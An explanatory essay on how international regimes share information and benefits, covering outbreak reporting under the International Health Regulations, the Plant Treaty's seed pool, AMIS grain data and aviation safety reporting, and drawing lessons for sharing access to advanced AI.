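# Sharing Information and Benefits in International Regimes, and What It Means for Advanced AI

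## What sharing mechanisms are and why states need them

International sharing mechanisms are standing arrangements through which states, and often companies and laboratories, provide things others need, such as outbreak warnings, seeds, virus samples, the know-how for a power reactor, or money. Governments have built them for farming, public health, food markets, aviation, nuclear energy and the ozone layer. In recent years researchers have also proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies hold systems that much of the world would like to use and that could do harm far from where they were built.

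Most sharing mechanisms belong to a regime. *Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner 1982) defines international regimes as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in a given field. In other words, a regime is the treaties, rules, bodies and habits by which states govern one matter together. *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane 1982) compares regimes to long-term contracts rather than weak governments. States often bend or renegotiate the rules, and nobody enforces them automatically. Regimes are useful mainly because they let each party form a steady expectation of what the others will do.

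Information sharing means passing on warnings, data or research findings that others can act on. Benefit sharing means giving others part of the products, technology, skills or money that a resource or technology yields. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, lists three ways to do this for AI: sharing inputs such as computing power or data, widening access to AI systems, and handing over part of the proceeds. Access and benefit sharing is a bargain in which the user of a resource owes something in return to its provider or to a common fund.

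Three kinds of bargain recur in sharing mechanisms, often in combination. In a common pool, every member contributes what it holds and may use what the others contribute, as members of the 2001 Plant Treaty do with the seed of listed crops. In an exchange of access for benefits, the holder of a resource lets others use it and receives part of what they make from it. For example, countries provide influenza virus samples, and vaccine makers promise vaccine in return. In a trade of technology for restraint, a state receives know-how or equipment in return for giving up something dangerous. The nuclear bargain, for example, offers help with civilian nuclear energy to states that renounce nuclear weapons.

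### Why sharing falls short without rules

Suppose that ten states could each share something useful, such as a year of disease data. Each contribution gives every state, including the contributor, 1 unit of benefit, but the contributor loses 5 units by sharing. A state that contributes alone therefore ends 4 units worse off, while if all ten contribute, each ends 5 units better off. Every state would prefer that all contribute, but none has a reason of its own to do so. If *k* of the other nine contribute, a state ends with *k* units if it holds back and *k* + 1 − 5 = *k* − 4 if it contributes, so holding back is always better by 4. Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free riding.

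The calculation changes if one state is large. A state that gained 6 from each contribution would contribute even if no other state did. Hegemonic stability theory builds on this point, holding that a dominant power supplies the regimes that everyone uses. Keohane thought the theory was incomplete because it explains the supply of regimes but not why states want them. It also did not explain why regimes were so much more extensive in his day than in the late nineteenth century, another period of supposed dominance by one power.

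The outcome changes again if the states meet every year, can see who gave, and stop giving as soon as one state stops. The defector gains 4 in the year it defects (9 instead of 5) and loses 5 in every year after that (0 instead of 5), so a government that plans beyond the next budget keeps giving. This depends heavily on the states being able to see who gave, and on the others being willing to stop giving even though that hurts them too.

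States free ride to avoid the burden of contributing, but they withhold bad news because of how others will react. A report of an outbreak takes almost no effort to send, and other states sensibly respond by closing borders, cancelling orders and warning their travellers. These responses harm the reporting state when it is least able to bear the losses. Even a well-meaning government therefore has a reason to wait another week and hope that the illness turns out to be something ordinary. A company deciding whether to reveal a flaw in its product is in much the same position.

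Another problem arises when one side must deliver before the other. For example, a country has a plant sample that would cost it 2 to send. A foreign company can make 10 from the sample and promises to pay 4 once it has a product to sell. If both keep to the deal, the country gains 2 and the company 6. But when the payment falls due, the company already has the sample and would only lose 4 by paying. A country that foresees this will not send the sample, and the joint gain of 8 is lost. The country lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise it has reason to expect the company to keep. Payment in advance would help the country, but it would shift the risk to the company, which cannot know beforehand whether the sample will yield a product.

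Keohane based his account of what regimes can do on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who identified when independent parties can bargain to an efficient result, one that nobody can improve on without making somebody else worse off. They need a legal framework that fixes who is liable for what, perfect information, and bargaining that takes no time, effort or money. World politics offers none of these. A regime is useful to the extent that it partly supplies any of them, for example by recording who contributed, setting an agreed consequence for a company that does not pay, or providing terms that the parties need not renegotiate each time. Avoiding repeated negotiation also explains why states use regimes instead of striking deals one by one.

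A regime can do all this and still be unfair. Keohane assumed only that each member does at least as well inside the regime as outside it, under constraints that powerful states may have set beforehand. Weak states may join and receive less than other members. Outsiders can lose, possibly more than the members gain.

### Shutting out those who do not pay

A state can free ride only if it can benefit from what others give while giving nothing itself. A supplier can withhold vaccine doses, reactor fuel or computer time from those who have not paid, but it cannot withhold a published gene sequence or a research finding in the same way, because anyone who has seen it can copy it and pass it on.

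Suppose that in the ten-state example only the givers may draw on the contributions. This leaves a giver's position unchanged but reduces the reward for holding back, because a state that does so can no longer use what the others contribute.

| Other states that give | Result of giving | Result of holding back, open to all | Result of holding back, non-givers shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
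| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

Once five states have joined the pool, each additional state gains by joining. No state wants to be among the first few, so someone still has to bring in about six together, but after that the pool sustains itself. This is a much easier problem than the open version, where states are always tempted to leave.

Excluding states that don't contribute can also harm those that do. A country that misses an outbreak warning because it had not paid its dues may pass the disease on to countries that had. Sharing a warning with one more country takes nothing from the sender, so exclusion mostly defeats the purpose, and the designer has to find another reason for states to contribute. Exclusion is the obvious tool for doses or machines, because one user's share leaves less for others.

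### From common heritage to state sovereignty

Plant breeders work from seeds and cuttings of modern varieties, old farm varieties known as land races, and wild relatives of crops. Most of the land races and wild plants grow in developing countries, which in the 1980s had few facilities for breeding from them. In November 1983 the conference of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a non-binding agreement, the *International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources*. It rested on the principle that these resources are "a heritage of mankind" and should be available without restriction. (The familiar phrase "common heritage" appears in FAO's 1989 resolutions, not in the 1983 text.) Governments that joined were to let researchers and breeders have samples free of charge, by exchange, or on mutually agreed terms.

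The definition of what was to be available caused trouble because it covered not only land races but also breeders' current lines, the unfinished varieties from which seed companies expect to earn money. Eight developed countries recorded reservations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the talks, *Negotiations on the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources* (2001). *Origin of the concept in FAO*, a history of farmers' rights, records that only 74 of FAO's 156 members had expressed support by March 1985. Several governments explained that their own laws on plant breeders' rights determined how far they could go. The opposite complaint, at least as strong, was that breeders in some countries could claim a legal share of the income from a new variety, while the peoples whose farmers had bred its ancestors over many generations could claim nothing.

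FAO first tried to fix this within the Undertaking. The *Agreed Interpretation of the International Undertaking* (1989) accepted breeders' rights, recognized farmers' rights alongside them, and added that "free access" does not mean free of charge. Farmers' rights depended on an international fund. FAO's *Progress Report on the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources* (1991) noted that contributions to the fund were not mandatory, and reported an expert meeting's estimate that at least $500 million a year would be needed to make a start. Breeders' rights, by contrast, were backed by law in several countries. In November 1991 the FAO conference declared that nations have sovereign rights over their plant genetic resources, and that breeders' lines under development should be available only at their developers' discretion.

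The Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature in June 1992 and entered into force in December 1993, put states' sovereignty over genetic resources into a binding treaty. Under Article 15, national governments decide on access to these resources. A user needs the providing state's prior informed consent, unless that state waives this requirement, and the two sides agree on the terms. Parties must also take measures aimed at sharing research results and commercial benefits fairly with the provider. Article 1 makes such sharing one of the treaty's three objectives, alongside conservation and sustainable use.

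In 1983, holders of seeds were expected to grant access to them, whereas after 1992 users had to ask permission and holders could set terms. The break with the earlier approach was only partial. FAO's secretariat was already arguing in early 1991 that a heritage of mankind is fully compatible with sovereignty, just as a World Heritage site stays under the authority of the country where it stands, and Article 15 still asks states to make access easier for environmentally sound uses. Requiring permission gave providers something to bargain with, but it also meant a separate negotiation with each provider, which is a heavy burden for a breeder who crosses plants from a dozen countries. Through the Plant Treaty, sovereign states later chose to restore a pool for listed crops.

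### How AI differs from seeds and viruses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems on text, images and other data, using an enormous computation to adjust a very large set of numbers, called model weights, until the system performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the system and alter it. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run these systems, and it comes from specialised chips in large data centres.

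A few companies in the United States and China hold most of what is valuable in advanced AI. Crop diversity and new viruses, by contrast, turn up in many places, including poor countries, so poor countries have had something rich ones wanted. Most governments have little advanced AI to trade, but they may have markets, data or electricity to offer, or their agreement to safety rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, suggests that access to frontier systems could draw states into a governance regime, though it calls the idea speculative. The paper also questions how much access alone would help societies that lack the infrastructure and training to use it.

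The lead may not last, either. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. A promise of access to the frontier therefore keeps its value only if it continually extends to newer models, and the threat to withdraw an old model soon stops deterring anyone.

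AI also differs from seeds and viruses in how it is copied. Seeds and viruses multiply, but somebody has to hand over a physical sample and then grow it. Model weights are a file, and once a developer has published them or a thief has taken them, no one can recall the copies. If the developer instead keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send in requests, it can cut a customer off at any time. A supplier of compute can do the same as long as it keeps the chips. AI therefore offers a clearer choice than seeds did, because what is shared largely determines whether the sharer can exclude anyone later.

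Finally, the same capability can help or harm. Ho and colleagues point out that systems able to advance drug discovery can also reinvent dangerous chemicals, and they warn of AI-built cyberweapons that scan software for weaknesses and threaten critical infrastructure. The same kind of scan, run by the software's owner, would find the weaknesses in time to repair them. Virus samples can also be used for both good and harm to some extent, though this is much less true of seeds. The ten-state example assumed that every contribution yields 1 to every state. For some AI capabilities the yield may be negative for some or all states, and a mechanism that increases sharing would then make matters worse. GovAI warns that some forms of benefit sharing could raise security concerns, and suggests starting with the low-risk ones.

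### Five questions for judging a mechanism

Five questions will do for judging any sharing mechanism, in AI or elsewhere. The 1983 Undertaking is a convenient one to try them on.

1. Who holds the thing? Governments and public gene banks held many of the land races, but companies held many of the breeders' lines, and the laws of many states gave governments no power to make companies hand them over.
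2. What do the holders get for sharing? They got access to everyone else's material, which was worth most to countries that already had a breeding industry. Farmers got nothing that anyone was bound to pay.
3. Who performs first? The provider of the sample did. Training and money were to come later, and on money the governments had promised only to consider measures.
4. Can the mechanism shut out those who do not pay? In 1983 the principle was availability without restriction. The interpretation of 1989 limited the benefits to countries that had adhered, which is hard to police once a seed has left the gene bank and multiplied in somebody's field.
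5. What follows a breach? Very little did. The agreement bound nobody, and a government that had adhered owed FAO a yearly account of the measures it had taken or proposed to take.

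## Getting bad news reported early: outbreaks, food markets and air safety

A health ministry that learns of a dangerous new illness usually has a few days before anyone abroad hears of it. Whether it warns other countries in that time depends largely on what it expects to happen if it does, and if it stays silent. Early-warning regimes try to change those expectations, and governments have designed them quite differently for outbreaks, food markets and air safety.

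### Reporting, silence and delay in numbers

Suppose reporting an outbreak would cost a state 100 in lost trade and travel but bring it help worth 20, such as laboratory staff, medicines and money. Reporting would then cost it 80 overall. If the state keeps quiet, there is a 60% chance that others find out anyway, and it then loses 120 because they react to the concealment as well as the disease. Silence therefore costs 0.6 × 120 = 72 on average, 8 less than reporting, so the state stays silent. Help worth 30 would reverse the decision, because reporting would then cost only 70.

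More generally, let *L* be a state's loss from reporting an outbreak, *H* the value of the help it then receives, *p* the chance that others discover the outbreak if the state stays silent, and *D* its loss if they do. The state reports when *L* − *H* is less than *p* × *D*. The table shows how much each quantity would have to change, with the others held fixed, to alter the state's decision.

| Quantity | In the example | The state reports if it is | What a regime can do about it |
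|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after a report (*L*) | 100 | below 92 | restrain other states' travel and trade measures, or protect the reporter |
| Help after a report (*H*) | 20 | above 28 | promise experts, medicines or money |
| Chance of discovery (*p*) | 60% | above about 67% | use press reports and other unofficial sources |
| Loss if discovered (*D*) | 120 | above about 133 | punish concealment |

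A government can also wait before reporting. Suppose there is a 30% chance that within a week the illness turns out to be something ordinary, and that nobody abroad will notice in the meantime. Even with help worth 30, the government loses 70 by reporting today but only 0.7 × 70 = 49 on average by waiting. More help does not remove the incentive to wait, because the government still receives it a week later. For waiting to be no better than reporting today, the loss from a late report would have to rise by 30, to 100 (0.7 × 100 = 70). Refusing all help to late reporters would just about achieve that, but it would also leave the outbreak to grow, which would harm everyone.

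The figures are invented, and they treat the state as a single decision-maker. A provincial official who expects to lose his job over an outbreak has different incentives and may never report it to the national government.

### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules on outbreak reporting, and 197 states are parties to them. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the current version in 2005 and amended it in 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the text with the changes marked.

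The procedure begins in clinics and villages. Each state must be able to detect disease or death above the expected level anywhere in its territory, and local staff must pass on the essential facts immediately. Once a report of an urgent event reaches the national level, the government should be able to assess it within 48 hours. If the event is notifiable, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, through an office that WHO can reach at any time of day. These limits add up to three days at most, not counting the time the report takes to reach the national level.

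For the assessment, officials use a flow chart in Annex 2, which the Regulations call the decision instrument. An unusual or unexpected case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype or SARS goes straight to WHO. For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and some others, and for any other event of possible international concern, officials answer four questions:

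1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state that answers "yes" to two of the questions must notify. The last question is an odd one to include, because the prospect of restrictions, which makes a government want to keep quiet, is also one of the grounds on which it must report.

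The chart does not require a laboratory diagnosis. A cluster of unexplained deaths will often justify a "yes" to the first two questions, and in 2024 the member states added explicit mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared. Governments can still choose a late starting point for the reporting deadline. Under the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, British officials notify WHO of a disease on the always-notify list within 24 hours of confirming it, after the health department has signed off. They may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO sooner, but need not.

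Article 9 allows WHO to take account of reports from sources other than the government, which in practice means newspapers, doctors' messages and social media. WHO must then ask the state concerned to verify the report, and the state has 24 hours to reply and provide what information it has. Other states must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, when they find signs of a risk abroad, such as a sick traveller. These rules work by raising the chance that an unreported outbreak will be discovered. WHO used them at the start of COVID-19. Its China office picked up a notice from the Wuhan health authority on 31 December 2019, WHO asked for information the next day, and Chinese officials supplied it on 3 January. Unofficial sources brought the outbreak to light within hours, but the 24-hour limit had no evident effect on how quickly China replied.

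A state that reports gets some initial protection, because WHO generally keeps the information from other states until a condition for release applies, such as confirmed international spread or an official emergency. Until then, WHO may use the report to verify the event and offer assistance. The Director-General decides whether there is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected state first, but the state has no veto. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the matter goes to a committee of experts.

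Under Article 43, other states may respond with stricter measures than WHO recommends, but they must base them on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict traffic more than reasonably available alternatives would. A state that turns back travellers or goods, or holds them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its health reasons within 48 hours of acting and review the measure within three months. WHO may ask it to reconsider, and a state harmed by the measure may ask for consultations. But the Regulations provide no fine for an unjustified ban or compensation for the country it harms.

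The 2024 amendments did little about that gap. Several governments had proposed to narrow the discretion that Article 43 leaves, and the only change to survive was that the Director-General may now help the two sides to consult. The amendments did more on the other quantities:

- A state with too little information to complete the flow chart "should" now keep WHO advised, where the old text had "may".
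- If a state turns down WHO's offer to collaborate, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it. This too was "may" before.
- WHO must work to remove barriers to medicines, vaccines and other products that states need in an emergency. A new mechanism is to coordinate funding, though it is not a new fund. (The exchange of virus samples for vaccines is a separate bargain.)
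- A new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial disruption.
- A committee of the parties oversees implementation, by advice and mutual learning. It is not a compliance body.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most states. Eleven states rejected them, including the United States, Canada, Germany and Brazil, though seven did so only until their parliaments could approve them.

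### SARS and Omicron

The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations was a response to severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), as the National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) recounts. The first known patient fell ill in the Chinese province of Guangdong on 16 November 2002. China's health ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths to WHO on 11 February 2003, 87 days later and a day after rumours of the disease had reached WHO's Beijing office. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. On 20 April the Chinese government raised its count for Beijing from 37 cases to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. By July, when WHO declared the outbreak contained, about 8,100 people had caught the disease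 and 774 had died.

China had not broken the Regulations of the time, which covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Its government had found silence less damaging than reporting, until the silence failed. Lee and McKibbin (2004), in *Estimating the Global Economic Costs of SARS*, simulated how people and investors had reacted and estimated that the world economy lost about $40 billion in 2003. In their model, China lost about 1% of its output for the year and Hong Kong about 2.6%. The estimate covers the whole scare, so it doesn't isolate the losses that China's silence added. Hong Kong's figure does suggest that much of the harm from one government's delay falls on people elsewhere. A government that counts only its own losses will therefore stay silent more often than other countries would want.

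South Africa and its neighbours had the opposite experience in November 2021. South African scientists found a coronavirus variant with an unusual number of mutations in samples taken in the middle of the month, and the government reported it to WHO on 24 November. WHO named it Omicron on 26 November. That day Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries, and from 29 November the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in any of eight southern African countries. Britain lifted its measures on 15 December and the United States on 31 December. By then, Dutch laboratories had found the variant in samples from 19 and 23 November, which showed that it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

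According to a quick survey by South Africa's tourism associations, their members lost bookings worth about 1 billion rand (some $60 million) within 48 hours of the British decision. The affected firms supplied that figure, which leaves out later rebookings and losses in neighbouring countries. The bans also cut off air freight, and Tulio de Oliveira, who led the sequencing work, warned that his laboratories would run short of the chemicals they needed to track the variant.

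South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for good science. That punishment is *L* in the example, and Article 43 did not lower it. It is harder to establish whether the bans make the next report less likely. South Africa had faced similar restrictions in December 2020, after it announced the Beta variant, but it still reported Omicron promptly. Its scientists routinely share sequences with colleagues abroad, so its government has little hope of keeping a variant secret. Such bans might well deter a country that has few laboratories and doesn't routinely share sequences.

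### Ebola in 2026: news that reached the capital late

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Ebola. Its first report listed 246 suspected cases and 65 suspected deaths, according to WKYU's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026). Infectious disease specialists saw numbers that high as a sign that the virus had been spreading for weeks. WHO declared an international emergency two days later. It judged that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for the new category of pandemic emergency, according to The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of 'worse' pandemic* (2026).

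Most of the known delays came before the steps for which the Regulations set deadlines in hours. The first known patient, a health worker, developed symptoms on 24 or 25 April, and WHO learned on 5 May of an unknown illness with high mortality in the Mongbwalu area, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville*, a Deutsche Welle article about the DRC. The Congolese Red Cross later described fear among local people after a series of deaths since 30 March, though no one has confirmed that this virus caused the deaths. Africa's disease control agency blamed the delay on local health staff not suspecting Ebola soon enough.

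They had some excuse. The outbreak came from Bundibugyo, a rare species of the virus. Authorities first tested for a different strain and got negative results, and many of the symptoms look like malaria, WHO officials said in *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa* (Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew). Staff then had to send samples to specialised laboratories through a region with armed conflict and poor roads. This doesn't look much like a government hiding an outbreak, although some organizations also criticised the speed of the official response. A state can't report an outbreak it doesn't know about, so penalties for silence or rewards for reporting would not have helped much. It would have helped more to have laboratories and trained staff there beforehand. In October 2026, WHO set a goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand a new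 threat within 24 hours of its appearance (WHO 2026).

After the outbreak became public, governments restricted travel as they had in 2021. *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (Tasamba, 2026) reported that Canada and the United States suspended visas or restricted travel for residents of the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, while Rwanda barred foreigners who had been in the DRC during the previous 30 days. Uganda limited travel from the DRC while other governments restricted travel from Uganda. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked governments to reconsider because such measures "discourage transparency and trust that saves lives" (Ada Derana, *WHO urges countries to reconsider travel restrictions amid Ebola outbreak*, 2026). In Kampala a week later, he added that Uganda was reporting openly and that the restrictions hurt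 its economy while doing little against the disease (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026). Under Article 43, he could ask governments to lift the restrictions but could not require them to.

On 5 June WHO and the African disease control agency launched a plan that appealed to donors for $518 million, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). By mid-November WHO had received reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO 2026). A government deciding whether to report an outbreak cannot know how much of such an appeal donors will pay. If it expects only half of a promised 30, the help is worth 15 to it, and in the example above it does not report the outbreak.

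### Food markets: reporting on a calendar

Alarm can also cause problems in food markets. In October 2007 India restricted exports of ordinary rice to protect its consumers, and Vietnam and other exporters followed. Importing countries hurried to buy while they could. The export price of Thai rice nearly tripled between late 2007 and May 2008, although world rice harvests had not failed. *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (Martin and Anderson, 2012) estimated that governments' attempts to shield their home markets explained about 45% of the rise in the world rice price between 2006 and 2008, and about 30% of the rise for wheat. Each restriction made sense to the government that imposed it, but together they largely caused the shortage they were meant to guard against.

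Poor information made this worse, because governments and traders did not know how much grain others held and tended to assume the worst. In June 2011, after a further price rise and a Russian ban on wheat exports, the G20 agriculture ministers set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS), which covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Its members are the G20 countries, Spain and seven other large producers, exporters or importers: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines, Thailand, Ukraine and Vietnam. Together they produce more than four-fifths of the world's supply of these crops. FAO hosts the secretariat in Rome.

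Each member names officials who send in its figures and forecasts for production, trade, use and stocks. The secretariat combines these with other evidence and publishes the result alongside the separate estimates of the US Department of Agriculture and the International Grains Council in a bulletin, the *Market Monitor*, ten times a year. The bulletin is free to everyone, so countries that send in poor data have the same access to it as those that send in good data.

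The regular reporting schedule partly replaces the penalties and rewards used elsewhere. An outbreak report stands out because a government sends one only when something is wrong. Governments submit grain figures every month, whether the news is good or bad, and alongside other countries, so traders learn nothing from the mere fact that a figure was submitted. This lowers *L* and makes a missing figure conspicuous.

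It does not make the figures right, and the stock data are the weakest part. Farmers and merchants hold much of the grain and have no wish to show their hand, while some governments treat public reserves as a matter of national security. Statisticians therefore often calculate stocks as what is left over:

closing stocks = opening stocks + production + imports − use − exports

Any error in the estimates of harvest or use carries into the much smaller figure for closing stocks. Suppose the world begins a year with 200 million tonnes in store, harvests 1,000 million and uses 990 million. Closing stocks are 210 million tonnes. If the true harvest was 2% lower, at 980 million, true stocks are 190 million, and the published figure is more than 10% too high. The error then carries into the next year's opening stocks.

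China shows how large such errors can grow. It holds about half of the world's wheat stocks and roughly two-thirds of its maize stocks, according to US estimates. In 2018 its statistical office revised ten years of maize harvests upwards by a total of 266 million tonnes. The US Department of Agriculture then raised its estimate of China's maize stocks from under 60 million tonnes to over 200 million, and estimated world maize stocks almost doubled in a month. AMIS had been publishing for years by then, but neither it nor anyone else could make a member allow its stocks to be inspected.

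AMIS also has a Rapid Response Forum, where senior officials from the member countries meet when markets look dangerous. Its largest test came when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because both countries were major exporters of wheat and maize. Russia and Ukraine both took part when the Forum met in March, according to the Food Security Portal, a website of the International Food Policy Research Institute. China and India do not appear in the Portal's list of those present. The participants discussed prices, supplies and likely scenarios, stressed the importance of keeping food markets working, and agreed to continue sharing reliable data, even though two of them were at war with each other.

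It did not stop the export restrictions. By April, 23 countries had imposed them, and 18 of these had banned some exports outright, according to the Food Security Portal. India banned wheat exports on 13 May. On 19 May the outgoing Mexican chair and incoming American chair of AMIS (2022), supported by all their predecessors, implored countries not to restrict exports. Glauber, Laborde and Mamun (2023) calculated in *Food export restrictions have eased as the Russia-Ukraine war continues* that the measures affected almost 17% of the world's food and feed exports, measured in calories, at their peak in late May.

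The restrictions eased afterwards, but prices also fell and a deal reopened Ukraine's ports in July, so the easing is weak evidence that AMIS helped. Better data can calm a buyer who wrongly fears that the world is running out of rice. They are much less useful for changing the policy of a government that knows how much grain there is and wants to keep bread cheap at home before an election. World trade rules allow temporary export bans to relieve a critical shortage of food, and the Forum can only try to persuade governments.

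### Aviation: protecting the person who reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its pilots, but no one passed the warning to TWA.

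The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting reports of such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that licensed them and could suspend them, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power over anyone's licence, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976 and has since received more than 2 million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

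NASA's analysts read each report and may call the reporter with questions. They then cut off the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamp it with the date and return it to the reporter, who then has the only proof of having filed. They add the rest to a public database, without names or other identifying details. If a report points to an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

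Pilots who report a mistake to NASA get two kinds of protection. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension on a pilot who can show that he reported to NASA within ten days. Pilots therefore have most reason to file when they think someone else saw what happened. The deadline discourages them from waiting to see whether anyone noticed, since they may lose the second protection if they do.

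The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and a pilot who has broken the rules in the past five years cannot use it. It does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them. Without these exclusions, a reckless pilot could avoid a penalty by filing a report. The FAA gives up little by offering the waiver, because it would not otherwise have heard of most of these mistakes.

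The reports are useful for finding hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are, because people choose whether to send them. If reports about one airport double, the airport may have become more dangerous or its pilots may have become more conscientious about reporting, and one cannot tell which from the database.

An outbreak regime cannot simply copy the confidentiality of air safety reporting. A warning about a runway sign is just as useful without the pilot's name, but a warning about Ebola is nearly useless without the name of the place, which is what other governments punish. (Reports of AI incidents may fall somewhere between, since only a few companies build the most capable systems.) It also matters who receives the report. NASA cannot punish the reporter and does not reveal the reporter's identity to the regulator, which can. WHO cannot punish anyone either, but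 its task is to inform the governments that may close their borders.

Aviation has a different arrangement for accidents, which can hardly be kept secret. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes the country where an accident happened responsible for investigating it. That country must notify the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each of them may send a representative to take part. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. The sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents. People speak more freely to an investigator who is not collecting evidence against them, so blame is left to separate proceedings. Investigators may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other uses unless the competent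 authority finds that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

The arrangement is weakest where the investigating state is a suspect. On 8 January 2020 Iranian missiles brought down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after take-off from Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian officials attributed the crash to a technical fault for three days, until foreign intelligence and videos made that claim untenable. Iran kept control of the investigation under Annex 13. Its final report, in March 2021, blamed an error by an air defence operator. Ukraine and Canada rejected that account as inadequate but had no right to take over the investigation.

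## Setting up a common pool under a standard contract: crop seeds

Unlike a government reporting an outbreak, a gene bank that sends out wheat seed doesn't have to worry about how neighbours will react, and it can always grow more. Sharing seeds is still difficult because breeders need them from a great many holders, and years pass before anyone earns money from a new variety. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, addresses both problems through a common pool and a standard contract. FAO's conference adopted it on 3 November 2001, it took effect in June 2004, and it now has 155 parties. The pool has supplied huge numbers of seeds but has brought in very little money from the companies that use them.

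### Why breeders need seeds from many countries

Farmers domesticated each major crop in one or a few regions, such as the Near East for wheat, Mexico for maize and the Andes for potatoes. Much of a crop's diversity still grows there, while farms worldwide depend on the crop. When a new strain of rust, a fungal disease, attacks wheat in one country, the gene that resists it may be in an old variety from another continent, and nobody knows beforehand which one. A breeder might order a few hundred samples, infect them all, and cross the handful that stay healthy with a local variety that yields well but catches the disease.

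The Convention on Biological Diversity calls for separate deals, but most would concern samples that turn out to be useless, and 155 states form 11,935 pairs that might have to negotiate. It would also be hard to work out how much each of a successful variety's many ancestors had contributed and divide the payment accordingly. The parties to the Plant Treaty therefore agreed in advance to supply one another's breeders on identical terms, and to have users pay into a common fund instead of paying the country that supplied the seed.

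The pool, officially the Multilateral System, covers only listed crops. The list consists of 35 crop genera (groups of related species) and 29 forage species, which are grown as animal feed (Tsioumani, Muzurakis and colleagues, 2025, *Summary of the Eleventh Session of the Governing Body*). Wheat, rice and maize are on it, but soybeans and many vegetables are not. Even for listed crops, a government has to supply only public-domain material that it manages and controls. Companies may keep their collections out, and breeders decide whether to release unfinished lines, as FAO's members had agreed in 1991.

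### How a seed gets from gene bank to market

The Governing Body, the assembly of the treaty's parties, adopted the standard contract in June 2006. A sample moves under it roughly as follows.

1. A breeder finds a sample in a catalogue and orders it. The gene bank sends it free or for no more than the handling cost, along with what it knows about the plant.
2. The breeder accepts the contract by signing it, clicking on a website or using the seed from a packet that has the terms inside. This allows research, breeding and training for food and agriculture, but not a search for new drugs.
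3. The breeder may not claim a patent or other right that limits access to the sample or its genetic parts "in the form received". A right over a new variety bred from the sample is a different matter, and the contract permits it.
4. A breeder who passes on the sample, or an unfinished line bred from it, must use the same contract. The obligations thus travel with the seed from one breeder to the next.
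5. The gene bank reports the contract to the treaty's secretariat. If a user breaks the terms, FAO may start a dispute on behalf of the pool, and this can end in binding arbitration.

FAO needs that last power because the gene bank has little reason to pursue a company for money that would go to the common fund. The gene bank also doesn't have to track what happens to each sample, so the system relies heavily on companies to declare what they owe.

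### What a seed company owes

A company that sells a new variety containing pool material can choose between two payments. The product payment is 0.77% of gross sales of that variety, which the company pays only if it restricts other breeders from using the variety for further research and breeding. The crop-wide payment is 0.5% of sales of all the company's seed of that crop, whether or not the seed contains pool material or other breeders may use it.

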